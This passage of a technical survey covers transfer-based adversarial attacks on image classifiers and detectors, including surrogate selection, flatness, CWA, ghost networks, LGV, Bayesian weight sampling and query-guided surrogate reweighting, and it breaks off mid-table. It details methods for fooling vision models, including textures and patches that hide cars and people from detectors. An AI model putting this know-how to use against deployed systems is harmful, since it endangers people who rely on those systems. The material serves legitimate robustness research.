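As Liu and colleagues (2024) added surrogates, the perturbations began to look like the target class. The effect is clearest at a budget of 64/255, eight times the usual one, where the altered images show cat fur, tyres, cargo on ships, antlers and feathers. The researchers write that the attack becomes a form of image generation at such budgets. They take the resemblance to the target class as evidence that large ensembles find features common to many models rather than settling into local optima.

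If a photograph of a fish now has visible antlers, the victim model's answer of "deer" is no longer plainly wrong. A fair test would show people the same images and record the budget at which their answers begin to change. Liu and colleagues (2024) report no such test for their classifiers. Until people start to answer "deer", the model is still wrong by the standard its users care about, because it gives a faint pattern more weight than an object anyone can see. The model is probably wrong in this sense for most photographs at 8/255, but that is much less certain at 64/255.

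A perturbation can also resemble the target and still exploit a fragile feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that robust and non-robust features are related, and that non-robust features may make more sense to people than the perturbations suggest. The paper uses this relationship to make targeted examples that transfer well. So part of what looks like noise may be a weak version of something meaningful, such as the texture of a cat's fur without the cat's shape. Goh found faint robust cues in perturbed images, which is consistent with this.

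On this account, the network's flaw is that it has learned a real regularity and gives it too much weight. Ordinary training rewards the regularity wherever it appears in the data, so replacing the victim with another network trained on the same photographs is unlikely to remove the flaw.

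## Choosing surrogates: different architectures or flat losses

Each doubling of the number of surrogates adds about the same gain, so large ensembles soon take too much compute to be practical. An attacker who can run only a few surrogates has to choose and use them well. One common recommendation is to choose diverse surrogates, so that the perturbation doesn't rely on the quirks of one family of networks. Another is to look for flat losses, so that the perturbation still works on a victim whose loss differs slightly from the surrogates'. But "diverse" and "flat" each have several meanings, and evidence that one kind of diversity or flatness helps is often weak evidence that another kind does.

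### What diversity and flatness mean

An ensemble has architectural diversity when its surrogates have different designs. There is no standard measure of this, but a simple one is the share of surrogate pairs in which the two models come from different families. Four ResNets score zero. Three Inception-type networks and a ResNet score one half, because three of the six pairs mix families.

Gradient diversity is how much the surrogates differ in the directions in which their losses change fastest. Researchers usually measure it by averaging the cosine between gradients over all pairs of surrogates, and a lower average means more diversity. A set of surrogates can score low on one measure and high on the other. In the 2016 experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, even two ResNets had nearly perpendicular gradients.

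Prediction diversity is the spread of the surrogates' outputs on the same image. Yao and colleagues measure it as a variance,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is surrogate $k$'s logit for the true class and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the $N$ surrogates. The same kind of variance appears in their split of the population's loss. It depends on the scale of the logits, so two networks with true-class logits of 5 and 10 have a variance of 6.25 even if they always agree on the label. The variance can also rise and then fall while an attack's success rate keeps rising, so a low value can accompany a weak attack or a strong one.

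Flatness can refer to the input or to the weights. Let $\ell(x, w)$ be the loss that an attack tries to lower, for an image $x$ and a surrogate with weights $w$. In an untargeted attack, this is the logarithm of the true label's probability. The two measures are

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \xi} \ell(x+\delta, w) - \ell(x, w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \ell(x, w+v) - \ell(x, w),$$

and a small value means a flat loss. Flatness in the input depends on where the adversarial example ends up, so an attacker can look for it with any surrogates. For flatness in the weights, the attacker needs suitable networks, for example ones sampled from a flat region that a single training run passed through. From here on, "flat" means flat in the input.

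### Picking surrogates with dissimilar gradients

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used gradient similarity to choose surrogates for attacks on object detectors, which are networks that locate and label objects in a scene. They designed a pattern for the surface of a car that would hide it from detectors at any viewing angle, and tested the pattern in a driving simulator. For every pair of detectors in a pool, they calculated the average cosine between the two gradients on a sample of images. They then chose surrogates greedily:

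1. Start with the pair that has the lowest similarity.
2. For each remaining detector, find its highest similarity to any detector already chosen.
3. Add the detector for which that number is lowest, and repeat until there are enough surrogates.

The selection procedure used only gradients, yet the resulting ensemble combined two convolutional networks, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, with two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet.

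The most useful test held the number of surrogates at two and compared different pairs. Adversarial examples made with Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs and gradients, transferred far worse than those made with pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Using four surrogates improved transfer further, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped little. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between its gradients and those of the other four. These results support choosing dissimilar surrogates, although the test covered only a few pairs, and some of the networks may simply be better surrogates than others.

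The choice of surrogates also affected which detectors became victims, because the victims were those left in the pool. The procedure picks as surrogates the detectors that least resemble the ones already chosen, so the remaining detectors tend to resemble at least one surrogate fairly closely. This may help explain why the attack succeeded more often on convolutional and transformer victims (82% and 80%) than on the surrogates (77%). An attacker facing an unknown detector could not rely on such a resemblance.

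Selecting for low similarity alone could also favor a badly trained detector. If its gradients were mostly noise, it would have low similarity to every other detector, so the procedure would pick it early. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that both too much and too little similarity harm an attack, but their procedure sets no lower limit. They rely on their fusion method to handle conflicts between the surrogates' gradients. The method divides the car's texture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, makes the gradients perpendicular and equally long within each patch, and gives more weight to surrogates that are harder to fool.

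A surrogate's similarity to the victim models also matters. When the researchers used one surrogate at a time, Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 did, even though YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. They attribute this to Swin-T's gradients being more similar to those of the detectors. An attacker therefore wants surrogates that differ from one another and each resemble many likely victims, but the greedy procedure measures only how much the surrogates differ.

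### The common-weakness attack

The common-weakness attack, or CWA, comes from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Its starting point is an approximation of each model's loss near a local minimum. Let $\ell_i$ be the attack loss on model $i$, and let $p_i$ be the local minimum of that loss closest to the adversarial image $x$. The slope at $p_i$ is zero, so

$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

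where the matrix $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at $p_i$ and describes how sharply it curves. The researchers set $\ell_i(p_i)$ aside because, they say, local minima in neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. The results they cite for this concern minima reached by adjusting weights, however, and an attacker adjusts the image.

They bound the second-order term, averaged over models, by a product:

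$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|^2\big].$$

Here $\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$. The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. To lower the bound, the attack looks for an image where the loss is flat and that is close to every model's minimum. Such an image is called a "common weakness". For one pixel with a curvature of 1 and a distance of 2, the extra loss is 2. Reducing the curvature to 0.1 lowers the extra loss to 0.2, and halving the distance instead lowers it to 0.5.

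An attacker doesn't know where the minima are, so the researchers replace distance with something they can compute. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient is $g_i = H_i(x-p_i)$, which gives $x-p_i = H_i^{-1}g_i$. At the minimum of the surrogates' total loss, the gradients add up to zero. With $n$ surrogates, it follows that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|x-p_i\|^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i>j} g_i\cdot g_j,$$

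where $M$ is the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$. Less opposition between the gradients therefore means a tighter bound on the distances.

This step conflicts with the aim of flatness, because a flatter loss has a smaller $H_i$ and hence a larger $M$. With one pixel and a slope of 1, the minimum is 1 unit away if the curvature is 1, but 10 units away if it is 0.1. The theory gives a reason to pursue both aims but does not show that an attack can achieve them together.

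Each step of the version with momentum, MI-CWA, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogates' fused loss and move a copy of the image a short way in the direction that makes the attack worse.
2. Take the surrogates one at a time. Compute each one's gradient at the copy's current position, scale it to length one, add it to a running total, and move the copy so as to make the attack better.
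3. Add the copy's total displacement to the outer momentum, and move the real image by the sign of that momentum.

The backward move is meant to favour flat regions, where a small push in the wrong direction does little harm. Taking surrogates in turn is meant to align their gradients, because each gradient is computed after the moves made for the earlier surrogates. The researchers prove that this raises the cosine between gradients when the inner moves are very small, but in their experiments each inner move had a length multiplier of 50. Spread over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about 0.13 per value, twice the perturbation budget. The proof doesn't cover moves of that size, and clipping must have cut many of them short. The researchers do show that the loss around MI-CWA's finished images is flatter, and the surrogates' minima closer together, than with the ordinary momentum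 attack.

The main test used 1,000 photographs, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. The six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12. The 31 victims were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences. Against adversarially trained ResNets, MI-CWA's success rate was about 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks. With a limit of 4/255, the average gain against adversarially trained victims was only about 5 points.

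MI-CWA computes two gradients per surrogate in each step, and the momentum attack computes one. To allow for this, the researchers also ran MI-CWA for only five steps. Its average success rate over the 31 victims was still higher than that of the other attacks, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead in this test.

They also adapted CWA to make a printed-style patch that hides people from detectors, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates. They measured mean average precision, which falls as a detector misses more objects. Across the six held-out detectors, it averaged 41.1% with a patch made on YOLOv5 alone, 37.4% when the attack averaged both surrogates' losses, and 12.4% with CWA. Changing how the attack used the two surrogates lowered precision far more than adding the second one did.

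### Flat regions that mislead an attack

A flat loss does not help if the attack fails throughout the flat region. For example, the loss can be very flat around an image that every surrogate classifies correctly and confidently. Yao and colleagues cite an analysis by Fan and colleagues (2024) that separates an adversarial example's local effectiveness from the loss connected with transfer. The analysis suggests that flatness alone does not determine transferability.

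Flatness can also be hard to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compare two definitions that earlier attacks used. Zeroth-order flatness, $\Psi_0$, is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\xi$ of the image, the same measure given above for the input. First-order flatness uses the steepest slope in that neighbourhood:

$$\Psi_1(x) = \xi \cdot \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\xi}\|\nabla \ell(x')\|.$$

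Suppose the loss rises and falls by 0.1 every 0.01 units. $\Psi_0$ is small because the loss never changes by more than 0.1, but the slopes are around 20. A small $\Psi_1$ rules out such ripples, but an attack that optimizes for stable gradients can still stop on a small plateau surrounded by steep slopes. Zhang and colleagues call this "deceptive flatness" and say it leads to overfitting the surrogate.

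They therefore penalise a weighted average of the two measures, $\beta\Psi_0 + (1-\beta)\Psi_1$. They report that the attack found flatter regions and transferred better than six earlier methods. But the weighted average cannot remove every deceptive plateau. A loss cannot rise over a distance $\xi$ by more than $\xi$ times its steepest slope, so $\Psi_0$ is never larger than $\Psi_1$ at the same radius. If the exact value of $\Psi_1$ is small, $\Psi_0$ must be small too. Adding $\Psi_0$ can still help in practice because attacks only estimate these maxima from a few nearby points. If the steep slopes lie beyond the radius, neither measure reflects them, and the attacker needs a larger radius.

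### Adversarially trained surrogates

Instead of searching for flat regions on ordinary surrogates, an attacker can use surrogates trained to resist small perturbations. Adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each training image within some budget and then lowers the loss on the result:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; w)\Big].$$

This flattens the loss around training images and also changes which features a network uses. Suppose one pattern adds 1 unit to each pixel value in one class and subtracts 1 in the other, while a second pattern adds and subtracts 6. A budget of 2 can reverse the weak pattern but not the strong one, so training a network to withstand that budget discourages it from using the weak pattern. An attacker with a budget of 16 can reverse the strong pattern, and must do so to fool this network. If ordinary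 networks also rely on the strong pattern, the perturbation should transfer to them.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested such surrogates on ImageNet. They took four small networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer), each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. They used one surrogate at a time, with an attack budget of 16/255, against eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attack added momentum to gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image. The table shows the victims' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

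| Surrogate | Accuracy of ordinary victims | Accuracy of adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered accuracy by 6 points on ordinary victims and by 35 points on adversarially trained ones. Comparing the two kinds of victim is less reliable because their accuracy differs even on clean images. Adversarially trained surrogates kept their advantage when the surrogate was convolutional and the victim was a transformer, and vice versa.

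Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the parts of the image that each kind of network uses. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation aimed at the body is more likely to affect other networks that recognise ostriches. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust features, but visualising what a network relies on does not prove that those features cause the transfer.

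Attacks from ordinary surrogates sometimes transferred well too, mostly to closely related models, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. So an attacker who knows the victim's architecture family may not need an adversarially trained surrogate. The experiment used only one training budget, so it does not show how much adversarial training is best. Too much could hurt transfer, because a surrogate that resists nearly every perturbation within the attack's budget gives the attacker little to exploit. Such a surrogate also may not rely on fragile features that ordinary victims still use.

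### Results with the same number of surrogates

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* also compares the attack's parts more fairly in a test that removes the two adversarially trained surrogates and uses only four ordinary ResNets. Every attack used momentum and ten steps. The table gives average success rates against 12 convolutional victims, three transformers and eight adversarially trained networks.

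| Attack | Gradients, relative to momentum alone | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 1 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| With random resizing | 1 | 92.6% | 69.9% | 37.4% |
| With the backward move, for flatness | 2 | 92.7% | 67.7% | 36.6% |
| Surrogates in turn, for nearby minima | 1 | 95.2% | 55.0% | 36.8% |
| Both parts (MI-CWA) | 2 | 95.0% | 53.1% | 36.7% |

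Taking the surrogates in turn worked best against convolutional victims and needed no extra gradients. It did worse than momentum alone against transformers, probably because an image close to the minima of four ResNets exploits something specific to convolutional networks. The step for flatness helped against both kinds of victim, but random resizing did about as well with half as many gradients.

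The researchers conclude that CWA remains superior even with such similar surrogates when it is combined with SSA, a method that alters the image's frequencies. Their figures only partly support this, since SSA did better without CWA on all three transformers and on seven of the eight adversarially trained victims. The in-turn method's result was very different in the main test, where it beat momentum alone by nearly 30 points on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The researchers attribute that gain to XCiT-S12, the one surrogate that resembled this victim. But adding XCiT-S12 also changed the number of surrogates and introduced adversarial training, so the gain can't be credited to mixing architectures alone. A cleaner test would replace one ResNet with an ordinary transformer and change nothing else.

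Another test in the paper shows that surrogates from more families do not automatically improve transfer. It replaced the four ResNets with three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152. With momentum alone, success was almost unchanged against transformers (56.6%) and adversarially trained victims (34.9%), but it fell from 85.9% to 77.1% on ten convolutional victims from other families or with other depths. The four ResNets came from the same software library as these ten victims, so similar training may have helped their examples transfer. The choice of family can also matter. MI-CWA fooled ResNet-152 99.5% of the time with four DenseNets as surrogates, but only 81.5% with four VGG networks.

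An attacker with a fixed number of surrogates should therefore choose them based on the likely victim. If the victim probably belongs to a family related to the surrogates, aiming for nearby minima gives the largest gain for the computation. If it might be a different kind of network, the attacker should include a surrogate of that kind, or otherwise use random resizing or look for flat regions. The choice of surrogate matters most for adversarially trained victims. With four ordinary ResNets, the attacks in the table differed by less than 3 points, whereas Awad and colleagues found that changing how a single surrogate was trained made a 35-point difference.

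## Many surrogates made from one model

Attackers may not have several suitable surrogates. ImageNet has dozens of public classifiers, but a more specialised task may have one or none, and training more takes a lot of computation. Training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes about 1.4 billion billion arithmetic operations, according to figures in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020). Every extra surrogate also takes up memory and adds a gradient computation to each attack step.

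Virtual surrogates avoid some of these drawbacks. They are variants of one trained network, and the attacker makes them by changing its layers, weights or inputs.

### Ghost Networks

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) randomly disturbs a network's layers while the attack runs. In Inception networks it uses dropout, which sets a random fraction Λ of the values entering each block to zero and divides the rest by 1 − Λ to keep the average the same. For Inception v3, Λ is 0.006.

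ResNets get a different treatment. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its own input, which reaches the sum through a "skip connection". The attack multiplies that input by a random number:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \text{ uniform between } 1-\Lambda \text{ and } 1+\Lambda .$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to block $l$ and $F_l$ is the block's own computation. For ResNet-50, Λ is 0.22. The researchers chose each Λ so that accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 10%. An attack step then goes as follows:

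1. Draw new random numbers for every block, which gives a new "ghost" of the network.
2. Compute the ghost's gradient and use it to update the image.
3. Discard the ghost.

The table compares the cost of a ten-step attack for real and virtual surrogates.

| Surrogates | Gradients | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real networks, all at every step | 100 | 10 |
| Ten real networks, one per step | 10 | 10 |
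| Ten variants, all at every step | 100 | 1 |
| One fresh variant per step | 10 | 1 |

The tenfold reduction in gradient computations comes from using one surrogate per step, which an attacker can also do with separately trained networks. Using variants of one model instead reduces the training and storage needed.

Li and colleagues tested several of these arrangements with momentum, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates on eight victim models, three of them adversarially trained.

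| Surrogates | Gradients | Made from ResNet-50 | Made from Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 10 | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| One ghost throughout | 10 | 17.4% | 5.6% |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 10 | 39.4% | 17.6% |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 100 | 44.5% | 17.9% |
| A hundred ghosts, ten per step | 100 | 50.6% | 28.3% |

A single ghost is a worse surrogate than the original network, but using ten ghosts in turn, one per step, beats the original with the same amount of computation. Using the same ten ghosts together at every step takes ten times as much computation and gains 5 points with ResNet-50 and almost nothing with Inception v3. An attacker who is going to compute 100 gradients anyway does better to use a different ghost for each one.

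To compare ghosts with real surrogates, the researchers trained two more ResNet-50s. They averaged success rates over nine victims, including the original ResNet-50, which inflates all four figures. Attacks made with the original alone succeeded 37.2% of the time, and attacks made with the three real networks together succeeded 46.8% of the time. Three fixed ghosts of the original also reached 37.2%, while thirty ghosts, used three per step, reached 52.5%. Ghosts can therefore beat real networks, but only in much larger numbers. The real networks also shared one architecture, and an ensemble of different architectures would have been harder to beat.

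The ghosts' predictions differed from one another at least as much as those of the separately trained ResNet-50s. Yet adversarial examples made with three ghosts transferred far worse than those made with three real networks, so some of the ghosts' disagreement was probably just random error from the disturbances. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that ghosts improve transfer because the disturbances weaken interactions within the perturbation, meaning effects that arise only when several parts of the image change together. This explanation does not rely on diversity.

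### Weights collected during further training

Instead of disturbing a network at random, an attacker can train it a little longer and keep the weights it passes through. In Large Geometric Vicinity, or LGV, from Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, the attacker:

1. Takes a trained network and trains it for another 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training images) at a high, constant learning rate.
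2. Saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 20 to 40 sets.
3. Shuffles the sets and attacks one of them at each step.

Ordinary training lowers the learning rate towards the end so that the weights settle into a minimum of the training loss. Extra training at a high rate pushes them out again, and they move around a wider region where the loss is still low. This takes less than a tenth of the 130 epochs the same group used to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. The attacker has to store every set of weights but needs only one gradient per step.

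The next table gives success rates for attacks that start from one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 in the victim column is a separately trained network.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9% | 24.8% | 24.1% | 6.8% |
| Random resizing of the image | 75.0% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 15.2% |
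| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Part of LGV's advantage seems to come from the flatness of the training loss around its weights. The largest curvature of the loss fell from 558 at the original weights to 30 at the average of the collected ones. But flatness is not enough, because individual sets of weights from the run also lay in a flatter region than the original and still transferred less well. The directions in which the weights vary also matter. When the researchers replaced the collected sets with random noise around their average, the success rate dropped by 16 points on average. Adding the deviations from a second network's run to the first network's average weights gave a success rate 8.6 points higher than random noise did. Further training therefore seems to vary the weights in directions that are useful for more than one network.

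LGV's main tests compare it only with other attacks on a single trained network. Gubri and colleagues (2020) compared an earlier method from the same group, cSGLD, with separately trained networks. cSGLD collects weights during one long training run. The learning rate returns to a high value at the start of each cycle, which moves the network to a new minimum, and the run saves several sets of weights near each minimum. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs, with three sets of weights from each, give 15 surrogates. Against victims of the same architecture, these 15 were as effective as 4.3 to 6 separately trained ResNet-50s, depending on the attack. Training that many networks would have taken 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation as the cSGLD run.

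### Sampling weights around one network

The reasoning behind cSGLD is Bayesian. The attacker does not know the victim's weights, but can treat them as a random draw from the weights that training might have produced. Given the training data $D$, this distribution $p(w \mid D)$ is called the posterior, and the best untargeted perturbation is the one that raises the expected loss over it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[J(x+\delta, y; w)\big].$$

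*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) approximates the posterior over a large network's weights, which nobody can compute exactly, with a Gaussian around one network's weights. At each step, the attack makes several copies of the network, adds fresh random noise to every weight in each copy, and averages the copies' gradients. In principle, this can produce an unlimited number of surrogates from one model.

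Noisy weights can make a network inaccurate, so the researchers also fine-tune the network for ten epochs beforehand. The fine-tuning lowers the loss at the worst weights near the current ones,

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y; w+v)\big],$$

which favours weights where the training loss is flat. The full method centres the noise on the average weights of the fine-tuning run and adds more of it to weights that varied more during the run. The researchers call this last part SWAG, after an existing technique.

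They tested each addition on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps without momentum.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| With noise on the weights | 66.7% | 31.0% |
| With noise, after fine-tuning | 93.5% | 51.0% |
| With noise, fine-tuning and SWAG | 97.7% | 73.2% |

More than half of the gain on each victim came after the first addition, from steps that require further training, so an attacker who can only add noise to a downloaded network gains much less. Across ten victims, the full method averaged 91.3%, compared with 72.3% for LGV.

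Li and colleagues (2023) also ran the plain attack on four real networks together: ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. This succeeded 46.6% of the time over seven held-out victims, or 57.5% with SVRE, while using variants of ResNet-50 alone succeeded 92.2% of the time. However, the ResNet-50 used to make the variants had been fine-tuned for ten epochs to make it a better surrogate, while the four real networks were used as downloaded, so the result does not show that variants are better than real networks in general. A fairer test would fine-tune all four in the same way.

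### Transformed images as model variants

Changing the image can have the same effect as changing the network. If a network's first layer computes $Wx + b$, giving it the image at half brightness is the same as giving the original image to a network whose first-layer weights are $W/2$. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, call this "model augmentation". They treat $f(T(x))$ as a new model if the transformation $T$ leaves the loss of the network $f$ roughly unchanged.

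Their attack averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. They justify this by showing that the average loss of four networks hardly changes when the multiplier is between 0.1 and 1.3, but the darkest copy's multiplier, 1/16 (0.0625), is outside that range. Similar loss also can't be the whole explanation, because if $J(sx) = J(x)$ held exactly for every image, differentiating both sides would give the same gradient with respect to $x$ for the scaled copy and the original, and averaging them would add nothing. The copies are useful because the network's loss stays similar while its gradient changes.

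With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the five copies raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%, and against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 6.4% to 17.4%. The attacks with and without the copies both used a form of momentum that computes the gradient a little ahead of the current point. The copies need five gradients per step, so they take more computation than a fresh ghost.

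*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the Bayesian approach to combine sampled weights with transformed images.

### What variants cannot imitate

Variants of one network share its architecture and training data, so averaging over them cannot remove a quirk that comes from either. Suppose a network's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 1 that is common to all models for the task, one of length 1 that is specific to the architecture, and one of length 3 that is specific to the exact weights. The table shows the cosine between the averaged gradient and the common part, assuming the specific parts are independent.

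| Surrogates | Cosine with the common part |
|---|---|
| One network | 0.30 |
| Ten variants | 0.59 |
| Unlimited variants | 0.71 |
| Ten networks with ten architectures | 0.71 |
| Unlimited networks and architectures | 1.00 |

In this example, ten real networks work as well as any number of variants of one model. Actual variants would do worse because networks with similar weights also share some of the quirks of those weights.

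Measured results are consistent with this. Adversarial examples made from LGV's variants of ResNet-50 almost always fooled another ResNet-50 but fooled Inception v3 only a quarter of the time, which was still nearly five times the rate for the unmodified network. The method of Li and colleagues (2023) fooled most convolutional victims more than 90% of the time, but it fooled four vision transformers between 22% and 44% of the time. Examples made from the unmodified ResNet-50 fooled those transformers 4% to 6% of the time.

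Differences in training matter as much as differences in architecture. The same attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 11.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the plain attack, even though surrogate and victim had the same architecture. Input variants also help little against adversarially trained models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, variance tuning, which in effect averages the gradient over random points around the image, raised the momentum attack's success rate against a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%, but against an adversarially trained model only from 40.6% to 41.9%. A single gradient-sign step already reached 40.0% against that model, so the model would probably have misclassified many of those images anyway.

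The Bayesian argument assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training set. Gubri and colleagues (2020) extend it to unknown architectures by sampling weights for several candidate architectures, which again requires training several networks. None of these tests isolates the effect of different training data, so they give little guidance about a victim trained on a private collection of images.

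Separately trained networks can make better surrogates than samples from a single training run, even with the same architectures and data. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues held out each of five architectures in turn as the victim and used the other four as surrogates. They compared a single cSGLD run per architecture with four separately trained networks per architecture, which took four times as much training. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, the two methods were nearly equal against two ResNet-type victims. The separately trained networks succeeded 59.8% of the time against VGG-16 and 59.1% against VGG-19, compared with 49.2% and 45.2% for the cSGLD samples. When the budget instead limited the overall length of the change, cSGLD did better on all five victims. The researchers attribute its largest gains in this setting to the gradients of ordinary networks, which often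 vanish there.

### Adding variants to real surrogates

An attacker who has several real networks can make variants of each. Lin and colleagues ran the same attacks on single networks and on four together (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101), which allows a direct comparison. The table shows average success rates against three adversarially trained victims. All the attacks resize the image at random, and those in the last column also use the five scaled copies and the look-ahead momentum.

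| Real surrogates | Random resizing only | With scaled copies and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 16.2% | 30.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| All four networks | 56.3% | 81.0% |

Attacking four real networks without the copies worked better than attacking the best single network with them, and took four gradients per step instead of five. But adding the copies still improved the four-network attack by 25 points, though part of that gain came from the look-ahead.

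Ghosts also improved attacks on real ensembles, without requiring more gradient computations. Li and colleagues (2020) attacked five networks at a time and used a new ghost of each at every step. This raised success against a held-out Inception v4 from 66.6% to 79.2%. They also added ghosts to the attack that won the 2017 competition, which raised its average success against the three best defences from 33.6% to 39.6%. Against the winning defence, success rose by only 1.2 points, to 14.8%.

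The largest gains came from cSGLD. With four architectures as surrogates, replacing each ordinary network with a cSGLD run of the same length raised the attack's success rate from 49.7% to 79.4% against a held-out EfficientNet-B0, and from 61.0% to 90.9% against DenseNet-121. The attack computed one gradient per architecture at each step with both kinds of surrogate.

Combining different kinds of variants is less reliable. Random resizing and momentum together raised LGV's success against Inception v3 from 25.3% to 45.4%, but ghosts made from LGV's weights did slightly worse than the weights alone on all eight victims. Ghosts and LGV both vary the inside of the network, so the ghosts may add errors without much new information.

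A second real architecture may also add little once the variants are strong. When Li and colleagues (2023) combined their variants of ResNet-50 with variants of MobileNet, average success rose only from 92.2% to 93.1%. All seven victims in that test were convolutional, and success against most of them was already close to 100%. A second architecture could help much more against transformers, which the ResNet-50 variants seldom fooled, but the researchers did not try the combination on them.

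## Reweighting surrogates with a few queries to the victim

An attacker with several real surrogates still has to guess which of them the victim resembles, but a few queries to the victim can remove some of the guesswork. In a hybrid attack, the attacker computes perturbations on the surrogates and uses the victim's outputs to adjust the next attempt.

An attacker can also estimate the victim's gradient from queries alone, without surrogates. The simplest way is to raise and lower each pixel value slightly in turn, and compare the victim's scores for the two resulting images. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) report in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* that ZOO, an early attack of this kind, averaged more than two million queries per ImageNet image. Later attacks probe random directions and need far fewer queries, but often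 still thousands.

### Searching over weights instead of pixels

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces BASES, an attack that gives each surrogate a weight and uses queries only to adjust the weights. With 20 surrogates, it searches over 20 numbers instead of 150,528.

BASES consists of two nested problems. The inner one is an ordinary attack with loss fusion and fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

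$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x),$$

where $x$ has to stay within the perturbation budget. For a targeted attack, $L_i$ is surrogate $i$'s highest logit for any other class minus its logit for the target, so a negative value means that the surrogate outputs the target label. (In targeted tests, fusing losses did at least as well as fusing logits or probabilities.) The outer problem is to find the weights whose image $x^*(w)$ gives the lowest loss on the victim. The attack goes as follows:

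1. Give every surrogate the same weight, run the inner attack for ten steps and send the image to the victim. Stop if it succeeds.
2. Pick one surrogate. Make one set of weights in which its weight is higher by $\eta$ and another in which it is lower by $\eta$, and rescale both sets to add up to one.
3. Run the inner attack with each set and send both images to the victim. Stop if either succeeds.
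4. Keep the weights and the perturbation that gave the lower loss, and return to step 2 with another surrogate.

Suppose there are three surrogates, the victim most resembles C, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The victim's losses in this example are invented.

| Query | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
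| 3 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
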